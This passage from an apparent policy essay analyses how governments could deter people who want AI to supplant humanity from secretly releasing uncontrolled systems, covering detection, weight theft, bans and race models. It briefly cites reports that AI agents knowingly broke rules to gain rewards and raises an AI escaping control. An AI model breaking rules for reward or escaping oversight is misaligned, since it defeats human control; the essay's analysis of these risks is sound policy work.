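For punishment to follow, investigators must discover the failed bid, identify who made it and persuade the government to carry out its threat. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of punishment, *c*, is only 51 percent, well short of the 70 percent needed in the starting case.

Building a new system from scratch is the easier act to detect because it requires many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and usually a large staff. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licensing the sale of high-end chips, recording where each one goes and using firmware to check its location. Even so, a government can miss progress that does not show up in hardware. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials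 in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company use much less computing power than they expected.

Releasing an existing system is harder to detect in time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a single capable AI without safeguards. That person may need only a stolen copy and some rented computers. Inspecting data centres might not reveal the plan, so companies have to make the weights hard to steal and require more than one person to approve access to them.

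Investigators might also be unable to tell a crime from an accident. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules to get rewards. After a failed takeover, the developer could claim that the AI had escaped, and this might be true. If a government would punish the cause anyway, successionists could not avoid the penalty by obeying the law.

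False alarms would do similar damage. AI Frontiers describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. A domestic agency could make the same mistake about a company that was secretive for commercial reasons, but it can reduce the risk by inspecting the company first, which a foreign government usually cannot do.

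The most dangerous moment may come when the developer learns that the government knows. Suppose the developer now expects a general ban whatever happens, which leaves the cause with a 5 percent chance. Releasing an unfinished system with only a 5 percent chance of success would raise that to nearly 10 percent, so the threat meant to prevent the release would give the developer a reason to go ahead.

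AI Frontiers predicts a similar spiral between countries, in which each attacks early because it fears the other will. To reduce this danger, a government can disconnect the computers and secure any copies before it reveals that it has found the project. It can also announce beforehand that no general ban will follow if the developers stop and hand over the system before releasing it. They could still face prosecution, though the government might have to promise shorter sentences to persuade the less committed to come forward.

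### Would a government really ban advanced AI?

For most successionists, a general ban is the most frightening threat on the list, but it is also among the hardest to believe. It would close profitable companies, delay medical research, take away tools that many voters use every day, and weaken national power. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A developer who hears this has good reason to doubt that the American government would give up advanced AI for decades because a few people had broken the law.

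A failed takeover might change voters' minds, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to think the race would continue. In this model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the loser gets almost nothing. If either player's deployment goes wrong, the disaster hits both, so a player who waits is still exposed to the rival's disaster. The harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so even the threat of an enormous disaster does not make either player wait. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

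If Tan is right, a successionist can expect governments to resume building AI soon after a failed bid, which puts *r* close to *q*. But Tan's result depends on the race already being under way. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two countries can agree to hold back before a race starts, provided the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a joint ban may still be possible.

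A ban would have to be joint to work. If only the United States imposed one, other countries would carry on, and the cause's chance of success might fall only from 30 percent to 20. In the starting case, the expected loss would then be at most 8 points, against a gain of 14, so the threat would fail even if the ban were certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country can influence whether its rivals race, through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. An agreement between countries not to race would strengthen the threat against successionists as well as reduce the danger from the race itself.

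MIRI prefers to act earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or the number that anyone can gather in one place. These limits are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but they would apply whether or not anyone had made a secret bid. They would make a bid less likely to succeed, but they would also leave the cause with less to lose. If they cut the cause's chance of success without a bid from 30 percent to 10, and a bid still had a 20 percent chance, no punishment for a failed bid could deter it. If they also cut the bid's chance to 2 percent, a 37 percent chance of punishment after failure would be enough, again assuming that punishment left the cause with a 5 percent chance. Early limits therefore have to make a secret bid very difficult, because they take away much of the reason to wait.

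A general ban would also punish every AI researcher for a crime that a handful of people committed. The great majority do not want AI to replace humanity and could not have stopped the takeover attempt. As with Tom Tancredo's proposal to bomb Mecca, any small group could trigger the punishment, including a group that wanted it. Someone who thought all advanced AI should be illegal might stage a failed takeover to bring about the ban.

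Narrower penalties are fairer and more credible. A court could bar the people responsible from working on AI, and a regulator could close a company whose managers had helped them. Tan recommends making developers liable for the harm their systems cause. He argues that liability could discourage reckless deployment even if the worst outcome would leave no court to enforce it, because developers cannot predict how badly things will go. This makes sense for a company that hopes to make money, but someone trying to end human control has less reason to worry about a lawsuit. None of these penalties would set the wider cause back much.

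### What a government could offer

Lawful research gives a successionist something to lose. A government could license work on AI consciousness, or on how people and advanced AIs might live together, and withdraw the licence from any group that took part in a secret bid. If lawful routes raised the cause's chance of success from 30 percent to 50 percent, and punishment would still cut it to 5 percent, the chance of punishment needed to deter a bid in the starting case would fall from 70 percent to 28 percent.

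Most citizens would also object to the offer, because a government that raises *q* makes their eventual replacement more likely, or at least lets successionists believe it does. The government can honestly promise only a fair process in which people might one day agree to some form of succession but might well refuse. It should not try to deter these developers by funding a successor itself.

A slow and public debate would be such a process, but it is a poor bargaining tool. In a country that protects free speech, successionists can already argue for their view, and the government should not threaten to silence them because one of them commits a crime. Successionists may also expect to lose the debate. Someone who thinks voters will always reject succession would put *q* near zero and see a secret bid as the only chance.

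The debate might still reassure people who fear that one company or government will decide everything before anyone else has a say. Tan's related remedy for races is to share the winnings so that nobody has to be first. For successionists, the equivalent would be an agreement that no laboratory may take an irreversible step alone. This might appeal to Faggella, who favours international coordination. It would appeal much less to someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible, and who is probably more likely to attempt a secret release.
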